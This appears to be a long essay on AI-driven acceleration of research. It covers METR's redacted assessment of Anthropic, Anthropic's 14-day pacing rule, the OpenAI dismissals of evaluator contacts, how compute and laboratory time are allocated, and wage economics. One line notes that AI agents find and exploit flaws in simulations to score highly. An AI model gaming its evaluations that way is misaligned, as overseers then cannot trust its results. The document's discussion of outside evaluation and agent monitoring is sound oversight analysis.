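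METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures for computing power and staffing, internal surveys, spending on agents, and documents about work that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

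METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also made a very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

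Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The checking example shows one reason for this difference, since an agent can produce a result in minutes that takes a person half an hour to assess.

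The doubling is also open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The evidence for the 1.9 figure is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 80% figure.

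People were still directing research inside AI companies. METR heard that AI sped up research mainly by assisting staff and made few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes human researchers as controlling the process. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during its work.

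### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

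Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could give rivals "a roadmap". Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and backs a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

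McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish a recipe for faster training, but a weaker reason not to show the evidence in confidence to a second reader, such as a government body. The public has to trust METR for now, but a second reader could check METR's reasoning without telling competitors anything.

METR's second report that day shows that a reader with confidential access can find details missing from a company's public report. Anthropic had published a risk report in August and kept a fuller version private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated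 a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the report's public version could not have known how close this judgment was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration overall.

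METR (2026) had already objected in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded the general problem, writing of the company's long safety reports in a September essay that Ball quotes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

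METR could criticise these reports but had no power to stop a training run. It was in much the same position as the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on releasing proofs, except that it had seen the company's internal data.

### Anthropic's threshold and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress, roughly by doubling its pace. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. When METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

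Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its current models had caused a doubling.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out how Anthropic would slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under a new rule, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed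 pretraining its next model from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Safety, security and alignment work is exempt from the wait, so the people who test a new model get two weeks with it before it starts helping to build the next one. This is probably the rule's main benefit, because the delay is small. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei wants. The actual delay would be shorter than 84 days, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, much as OpenAI moved its chips to other models in August.

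Others object that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An evaluator inside the company could check the 14 days fairly easily from records of who used the model. Deciding whether a given experiment was safety research would be much harder, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

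In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about time, as Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no American company or law could do it alone.

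### Who may speak to an evaluator

Outside evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records exist and which numbers are misleading. A dispute at OpenAI in October raised the question of what employees may tell outside evaluators. Both accounts below come from *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

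The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, because a message to an evaluator can be part of someone's job and still include something the company had told them to keep confidential. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. But if employees can't tell what they may share, the cautious ones will say less than they are allowed to, and an evaluator can't know what it missed.

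METR published further work on OpenAI after the dismissals. METR's *Updates* lists a review from 22 October, less than two weeks after the announcement. For that review, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. Anthropic agreed the same month to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators who work inside a company will depend even more on casual conversations with its staff, so the company needs to tell employees in advance, and preferably in public, what they may discuss.

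## How compute, laboratory time and research money are allotted

AI companies own or rent the chips that their agents run on, so they can move computing power freely between projects. Most other researchers have to ask someone for computing power, laboratory time and money. AI has made it much easier to produce ideas that need all three.

### The validation bottleneck

An AI system can propose a thousand drug candidates in an afternoon, but a laboratory still has to make and test each one. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this limit the validation bottleneck. They work at Google DeepMind, but the views in the paper are their own.

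The bottleneck is much tighter in some fields than in others. Lean can check a proof without a laboratory, and the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the inflation-adjusted cost of getting a new drug approved in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, and by one estimate is now $2.6 billion. Clinical trials need volunteers and often years of follow-up. AI could make recruitment harder, because treatments tailored to small groups leave fewer people eligible for each trial. Testing a drought-resistant crop also takes time, because it has to grow through real seasons.

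Existing data and simulations can replace only some of this testing. Hospital records may show that patients on a drug did better without showing that the drug was the reason. Simulations simplify the world, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that they can exploit to score highly. Both are more useful for deciding what to test than for settling whether it works.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates would pass a laboratory test and that the laboratory can test 20. If it picks them at random, it finds

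20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2

successes on average, or one every five rounds. Having 10,000 candidates with the same share of good ones would change nothing. A filter that made one in ten of the tested compounds good would raise the average to two. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Whoever chooses the 20 therefore has more influence over what people find out than whoever generated the 1,000.

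### Twenty tests for a thousand candidates

For example, 600 of the candidates might be for obesity, 300 for a common cancer, 80 for infections that resist existing antibiotics and 20 for a parasitic disease of poor countries. If one in 100 candidates passes the laboratory test (an assay) and one in 100 of those becomes a drug, each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

An obesity drug might sell to 2 million people at $3,000 a year, bringing in $6 billion a year. A drug for the parasite might reach 200,000 people whose health services can pay $10 each, bringing in $2 million a year. Expected annual sales per candidate are then $600,000 for obesity and $200 for the parasite. Assume the other two diseases fall in between and that companies bid in proportion to expected sales.

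| Rule | Who gets the 20 tests | Who gains | What gets dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's choice | Cancer 20, if the owner sells cancer drugs | The owner | Everything outside its business |
| Highest bid | Obesity 20 | Companies with rich customers, and the laboratory that collects the bids | The other three diseases |
| Expert panel | Perhaps cancer 9, infections 6, obesity 5 | Applicants in fields the experts know well | The parasite, and odd ideas with little published evidence |
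| Lottery | On average obesity 12, cancer 6, infections 1.6, parasite 0.4 | Whoever enters the most candidates | No disease for certain, but any candidate, however promising, has only a 2% chance |

The owner's business and the panel's choices are assumptions, and a panel told to favour neglected diseases would choose differently. Any panel would struggle to read all the candidates. If three experts each spent 15 minutes on every candidate, they would need 750 hours in total, more than four months of full-time work for one person. They would probably let an AI system draw up a shortlist, which would give much of their power to whoever set up the ranking. Jimenez and colleagues warn that research methods become less varied when many groups consult the same models. If several laboratories also used the same model to rank candidates, a compound rejected by one would probably be rejected by the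 others too.

The lottery is the only rule here that gives the parasite a chance without anyone deciding to favour it. The probability of at least one test is

1 − (980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 961/981) ≈ 0.335,

or about one in three. But a company could enter another 1,000 obesity candidates at almost no cost. Obesity would then expect 16 tests, and the parasite's expected number would halve to 0.2. A lottery for machine-made ideas needs a limit on entries or a quality check before the draw. The British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have both awarded some grants by drawing lots among proposals that had passed such a check.

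### A market for data, ideas and laboratory time

Tomašev and colleagues want a market in which people and AI agents buy and sell what research needs. Agents would have budgets and negotiate with each other, and software contracts would make many of the payments automatically.

Ideally, the price of data would depend on how much it reduced the buyer's uncertainty about a question, but this is hard to know before seeing the data. For data used to train a model, Tomašev and colleagues suggest methods based on the Shapley value, which averages what a dataset adds across every possible order of adding the datasets. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with no data, 70% with either of two datasets and 80% with both. A dataset adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each is worth 15 points. With many datasets there are too many orders to try, and the agent needs an estimate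 before it pays.

The results of failed experiments are harder to sell, because a laboratory that advertises that a molecule doesn't work as a catalyst has already told buyers the useful part. Tomašev and colleagues propose that laboratories register a coded fingerprint of every experiment's inputs. An agent planning the same experiment would find a match and could pay to see the details. Sellers would put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found that they had faked results or run pointless experiments to collect fees.

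An agent with a new idea would register a time-stamped fingerprint of it. Other agents would bet credits on whether the idea would work, and a laboratory could buy the right to test it under a contract that would pay the originator if the test succeeded. For laboratory time, the researchers favour auctions in which agents bid on whole packages of resources, because an agent that wins time on an instrument but not the chemicals it needs has wasted its money.

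A log of every contribution would determine who gets credit. When a discovery earned money, the contract could divide it among the data's owner, the developer of the AI model and the person who directed the agent. Basic research may take decades to prove useful, so investors could buy shares in whatever reward it eventually earned. Tomašev and colleagues concede that nobody has an objective way to measure the impact of such research, and that calculating each contributor's exact share may be impossible. They don't discuss what happens if a model absorbed somebody's argument in training, as may have happened with the sphere-packing proof that OpenAI released in August. The log might then omit that person.

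They expect present liability rules to carry over fairly well, with institutions responsible for work done under their supervision. A contract would say in advance who pays if, for example, a badly specified task damages an instrument, and the log would show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Human experts would continue to oversee highly sensitive research on human subjects. The weak point is again people's time, because someone has to review far more cases and, even if software could settle the minor ones, decide which are minor.

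### Bids and ability to pay

The most serious objection to the market is that bids reflect wealth rather than need. In the assay example, the obesity candidates outbid the parasite's by 3,000 to 1, although each candidate has the same chance of becoming a drug and the parasite may harm each patient more. Tomašev and colleagues accept the objection. They expect agents that maximise returns to favour the illnesses of rich countries, as drug research has long done, and they admit that deposits on failed experiments would suit wealthy institutions.

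One proposed remedy is a prize for treating a neglected disease. To match a bid of $600,000 when the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, a charity would have to offer about $6 billion. The charity's expected cost would be the same as if it bought the test for $600,000, but it would have to convince bidders that it could pay $6 billion. Buying the test is much more practical for a small funder, though a prize would also encourage companies to pay for the later trials.

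Another way to separate bids from wealth is to give bidders an artificial currency. Feeding America, a network of food banks, has done this since 2005. Its members use the currency to bid for donated food, and those that serve more people in need receive more of it. A laboratory could likewise give research groups credits to bid for tests. Groups would bid most for the tests they cared about most, and a rich group couldn't buy extra credits unless the rules allowed it.

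Tomašev and colleagues also propose large public reserves of computing power for basic research. Software would quickly decide small requests, and people would handle large or doubtful ones. They add that scientists at poorer institutions may need compute grants, because scientists whose job is to direct AI agents can't work without access to them. The Leiden Declaration also asked governments for public computing.

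This case for compute grants is weaker in fields where validation is the bottleneck. In mathematics or computer science, researchers can use more computing power to check ideas as well as generate them. A biology group with a compute grant would mostly add to the thousand candidates and still have to compete for 20 tests, so reserved laboratory time would help it more.

Each of these remedies also needs someone outside the market to decide which diseases are neglected or who deserves credits. The market could cut waste by making failed experiments visible and selling laboratory time in usable packages, but a funder or government would still have to set the priorities.

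### Who gives researchers access now

None of the main programmes that give researchers access to AI and computing works much like the proposed market. The last column of the table below shows who can in practice cut off someone's access.

| Programme | Who may use it | Who selects | Who can withdraw access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's free accounts | Active researchers at selected universities | OpenAI | OpenAI |
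| Genesis Mission (US) | Teams from national laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits | The Department of Energy, after a merit review | The department, or a company that supplies a model |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Mainly researchers and teachers at US institutions | The National Science Foundation and its partners | The foundation, or whoever supplies the resource |
| EuroHPC (Europe) | Researchers and companies in participating countries | EuroHPC, on the advice of independent experts | EuroHPC, or the centre that runs the machine |
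| Emerald Cloud Lab (US) | Paying customers | Customers choose the experiments; the company chooses its customers | The company |

OpenAI's programme started with 10,000 places in the summer of 2026 and is due to reach 100,000 through 2027. To be eligible, universities must grant degrees and do a lot of research, which excludes many teaching colleges. Applicants describe their research and how they intend to use the models. An approved researcher can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total, so 100,000 places could mean only 20,000 successful applicants. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million that also covers other research schemes. OpenAI says its strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention, and participants do choose their own questions. But they have no promise of free access after 2027, and by then they may have built their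 methods around the company's models.

In the Genesis Mission, by contrast, the government sets the topics. President Trump launched the programme in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research. The Department of Energy invited teams to apply in March 2026 (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). According to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, they had to address at least one of 26 challenges, and small teams could expect $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selected projects, 168 led by universities and 19 by companies. Winners get AI models, agent software and supercomputer time, but the department can drop a project for any reason before it issues the award.

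In October the Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, the French computer scientist Jeannot (2026) describes Genesis as the most ambitious example of industrialised research and warns that political and industrial actors could capture the scientific agenda. But energy departments have always paid for energy research, and the March call was worth less than 1% of the 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The risk would be greater if programmes like Genesis became the only way to get access to the best models and machines.

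Genesis also shows how little say researchers may have over their tools. A fusion physicist, for example, could lose access to a model because of a dispute unrelated to fusion. Anthropic was among the first companies to join, but in March 2026 the programme's website no longer listed it. Anthropic had got into a dispute with the Department of Defense, the government had banned its products, and the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

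The Genesis Mission already allots some of its resources automatically. In FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*, the programme's head, Darío Gil, describes software that takes a scientist's question, books supercomputer time, analyses the results and triggers an experiment. Nobody needs to approve each booking, so whoever sets the software's quotas controls the allocation.

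The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024, linking researchers with companies such as NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, and is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre. The money is mainly for coordination. NSF lists the centre's jobs as running the national portal and bringing together computing, data and models from different suppliers. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes a monthly round for allotting resources. It also reports that NSF cut the expected number of new graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500, so the agency is funding fewer students to learn research as it expands access to computing.

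The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the EU and member countries to buy supercomputers. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is around €7 billion. The European Commission wants to add much larger "AI gigafactories" built partly with private money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the public may get a poor return if such machines only cut costs for private research. They propose returning part of the royalties from publicly supported discoveries to the public computing centres.

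Emerald Cloud Lab, a Californian company, rents out an automated laboratory. Customers write an experiment as code, and instruments in the company's building carry it out. This arrangement comes closest to a market, so a group with a good idea but no money can't use it.

These programmes are less independent of each other than they look, because OpenAI runs its own scheme and also works with Genesis and NAIRR.

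### Limits on grant applications

Funders face the flooding problem from the lottery example, since AI can write applications as easily as it can propose compounds. In August 2025, NIH (2025) published rules on AI in applications and limited how many each researcher can submit. According to a copy of the notice on FR Tracker, AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications, although few people averaged more than six a year.

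NIH accepts at most six applications per lead researcher a year. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* describes the limit, which covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions, but not training or conference grants. It took effect with the deadline of 25 September 2025. NIH counts an application in the year when its advisory council is due to consider it, so one sent in the autumn can count towards the following year's six. The limit still applied in 2026, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* applies it to that year's rounds.

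NIH also refuses applications if AI has "substantially developed" the whole or any section. If it discovers this after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, according to the University of Iowa's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. Researchers may still use AI to reduce their workload, and NIH published further advice on acceptable uses in May 2026, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. OpenAI lists preparing grant applications among the uses of its free accounts, and scientists who use them for this have to judge when the help becomes substantial.

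NIH can enforce its limit on the number of applications much more easily than its rule on authorship, because it can count applications but can't reliably tell who wrote them. The limit still allows a lot of growth. If 10,000 researchers each went from 1.5 applications a year to the maximum of six, the total would rise from 15,000 to 60,000. In 2023, several British funders, including Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, instead asked applicants to acknowledge any use of generative AI.

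Under a separate proposal, one person could lead at most two, three or four NIH research grants at once. UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* (2026) reports NIH's estimate that this would free $1.3 billion to $3.5 billion for 1,900 to 5,200 more researchers. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that 40% of nearly 3,300 responses opposed the cap, 27% supported it and 32% were mixed. Many people on both sides thought a senior scientist could get around the cap by putting a colleague's name on a grant and keeping control of the work. NIH had not decided by August.

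Other changes give NIH officials more say over the expert panels' choices. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the agency, which has $47.2 billion for 2026, has stopped using score cut-offs to decide what to fund. Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) describes the agency's August proposal to hide the final scores too, so that applicants and officials would see only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the bottom half. In the assay example, the panel would put 250 candidates in the top group and officials would pick the 20. This discretion could help an unusual proposal that narrowly missed a cut-off, but it would also make political favouritism harder to detect.

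### How AI changes the choice of topics

Scientists' own use of AI also affects which questions they study. The largest study of this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels on the F1 measure, which combines the share of flagged papers that had used AI with the share of AI papers the model found. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

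Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the rest. These differences may arise because ambitious or well-funded people take up AI sooner. The researchers still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Teams that used AI also had fewer junior members, 1.99 on average instead of 2.89, so AI may leave fewer places for young scientists even if it helps some of them get ahead.

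Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with another model, which turns each paper into 768 coordinates, with similar papers close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement between scientists in later work.

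This is good evidence that AI papers cluster together, but it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by 4.63%. AI papers were under 1% of the total, and the rest could have spread out in the same period. Papers about neural networks also share vocabulary, which might put them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ. Most of the data predates chatbots, although early results from the chatbot period look similar.

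Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens because AI works best where data is already plentiful. No funder or company has to order it. A scientist who wants citations and a job has good reason to choose a question with a large dataset, and if thousands do the same, questions without one get less attention. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, predicts that these incentives will keep pushing scientists to refine what they already know unless someone intervenes.

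Whoever pays for new data therefore strongly influences what scientists study later. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over decades. One of the Genesis projects chosen in October will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, which will probably draw AI research towards RNA. In the assay example, a lack of data could explain why the parasite had only 20 of the 1,000 candidates. Reserving tests for it would help those 20, but AI systems would have little basis for proposing better ones until somebody paid to study the parasite.

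## Whether anyone would pay people to do research

A charity that reserves laboratory tests for a neglected parasite wants a treatment, so it has no particular reason to pay people to do the research if machines can do it better and more cheaply. Economists disagree about how much paid work would be left, and much of the disagreement is about whether there will still be essential tasks that machines can't do.

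### Comparative advantage with numbers

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should specialise in whatever it gives up least to make, even if another producer is better at everything. In the example below, a unit of compute is enough chips to run an AI system for a day, and an exposition is a readable explanation of a proof.

| Producer | Proofs a day | or expositions a day | Proofs given up per exposition |
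| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit of compute | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One researcher | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose an institute has ten units of compute and ten researchers, and needs 20 expositions a day. If the researchers write them, the compute can produce 100 proofs. If the researchers prove theorems instead, five units of compute have to write the expositions, and the institute gets only 60 proofs. The researchers should write the expositions, even though a unit of compute can write twice as many as a researcher can.

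Comparative advantage gives a researcher work to do, but it doesn't guarantee enough pay to live on. Half a unit of compute can also write the two expositions a researcher writes in a day, so the institute won't pay the researcher more than half the price of a unit per day. If a unit costs $1,000, the most a researcher can earn is $500 a day. If the price falls to $100, the limit falls to $50 for the same work.

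Better models can lower the limit on the researcher's pay even if compute stays expensive. If a unit of compute could write 40 expositions a day, it would give up only a quarter of a proof for each exposition, and the researcher would do better to go back to proving theorems. The researcher's one proof a day is worth a tenth of a unit, or $100.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns this limit into a formula for any task that agents can do as well as people:

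hourly wage ≤ λ × *k* × *r*

Here *r* is the hourly rent of a chip, *k* is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour's work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that one human hour replaces. With chip rents of $2 to $5, Zhu gets limits of $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a leading model. These figures depend on the assumption that one chip-hour produces about an hour of skilled work, and they leave out the cost of checking that work.

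In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage will keep people in good jobs only if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. He therefore favours some restriction on data centres. Without such a limit, according to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, AI workers could multiply much faster than railways, buildings and other equipment. So many workers would then share the same equipment that an extra person would add very little output.

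### Falling prices for AI

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

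If the cost of an exposition fell 13-fold a year, the researcher's limit of $500 a day would fall to about $38 after one year and $3 after two. If the cost fell 4.7-fold a year, the limit would be about $106 after one year and $23 after two.

The cost of finished research probably falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, because somebody has to deal with failed attempts and check the result. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article made this point. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in cost may be due to a subsidy. Demand for AI chips also still exceeds supply, even though the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

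The effect on researchers' jobs is much harder to see. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists on teams using AI, and American graduate fellowships were cut, but both may have causes other than AI. OpenAI hired more safety researchers. None of this shows how AI has affected researchers' pay.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if machines could do every job. The Yale economist, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work ω,

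*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω).

*X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the part people do, *Q* is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. The model assumes that every α eventually becomes finite, that compute grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay people and machines for what they add.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is essential to growth, meaning that output can't keep rising unless the amount of this work rises too or its value grows without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that academic economics may be supplementary.

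Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even if people have a comparative advantage in some of it. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck left entirely to them would hold back an economy whose other parts kept growing. People can still work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

A person doing work that machines also do earns the value of the compute this saves, which in the exposition example is the same half a unit. People who do the remaining human-only work earn less than it would cost to automate it, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output. If all the people in an economy could save 1 million units of compute and the economy had 9 million, labour would earn at most 10% of income. With 999 million units, it would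 earn at most 0.1%.

Workers still earn at least as much in total as they did before AGI. Restrepo reasons that some of them could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In an efficient market they must already be earning at least that much, or the move would raise output.

An individual researcher can still lose out. Someone who does a bottleneck task that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, but it disappears when machines learn the last task that person's skills are good for. When Restrepo extends the model to science, scientists can still contribute, but progress no longer depends on them, because knowledge grows with the supply of compute and can keep growing even if the population shrinks.

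### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question the claim that workers would be better off. Restrepo compares AGI with a world that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and for a mathematician that part might well be proving theorems. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid the value they add.

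The model also assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output. Thompson and colleagues reply that rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could still limit growth. Scarcity also weakens the argument about the AGI-free zone, because its inhabitants would have to compete with a much richer economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

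Compute may not keep growing, either. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly improvements in ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Such a slowdown could still matter in the long run, although the 4.6-fold growth Epoch AI reports suggests AI hardware has not hit that limit yet. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision systems at some tasks for decades, even if the systems' costs halved every year. That estimate probably doesn't apply to research done on a computer, since a 13-fold fall is a cut of about 92% a year, rather than 50%.

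The most important premise is that machines can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to the model and finds that human labour can persist if automating these tasks is impossible or expensive enough.

### The slowest essential task

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already described an economy in which some tasks resist automation. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. With *n* equally important tasks, a simple version of their formula is

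*Y* = *A* × [(*X*₁^ρ + *X*₂^ρ + … + *X*ₙ^ρ)/*n*]^(1/ρ), where ρ is less than 0.

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, and each *X* is how much of one task is done. A negative ρ means more of one task can't make up for too little of another. Aghion and colleagues model the production of new ideas by combining research tasks in the same way.

If research consists of designing experiments and running them, with ρ = −1 and *A* = 1, then output is 1 when both tasks are at 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes design 1,000 times as productive, output is just under 2, which it cannot exceed however much design improves. Similarly, if a project needs six months of design and six months of experiments, making design instant still leaves six months of experiments.

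The people who do the remaining tasks can be in great demand. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a formula for the share of a fixed research budget that goes to people:

share = 1 / (1 + [γ/(1 − γ)] × *C*^(θ/(1 − θ))).

Machines do a share γ of the tasks, *C* is how much more work they do per dollar than people would, and θ plays the same role as ρ. The results below are for θ = −1 and a fixed wage.

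| Tasks done by machines | Machines' cost advantage | Share of the budget spent on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | None | 10% |
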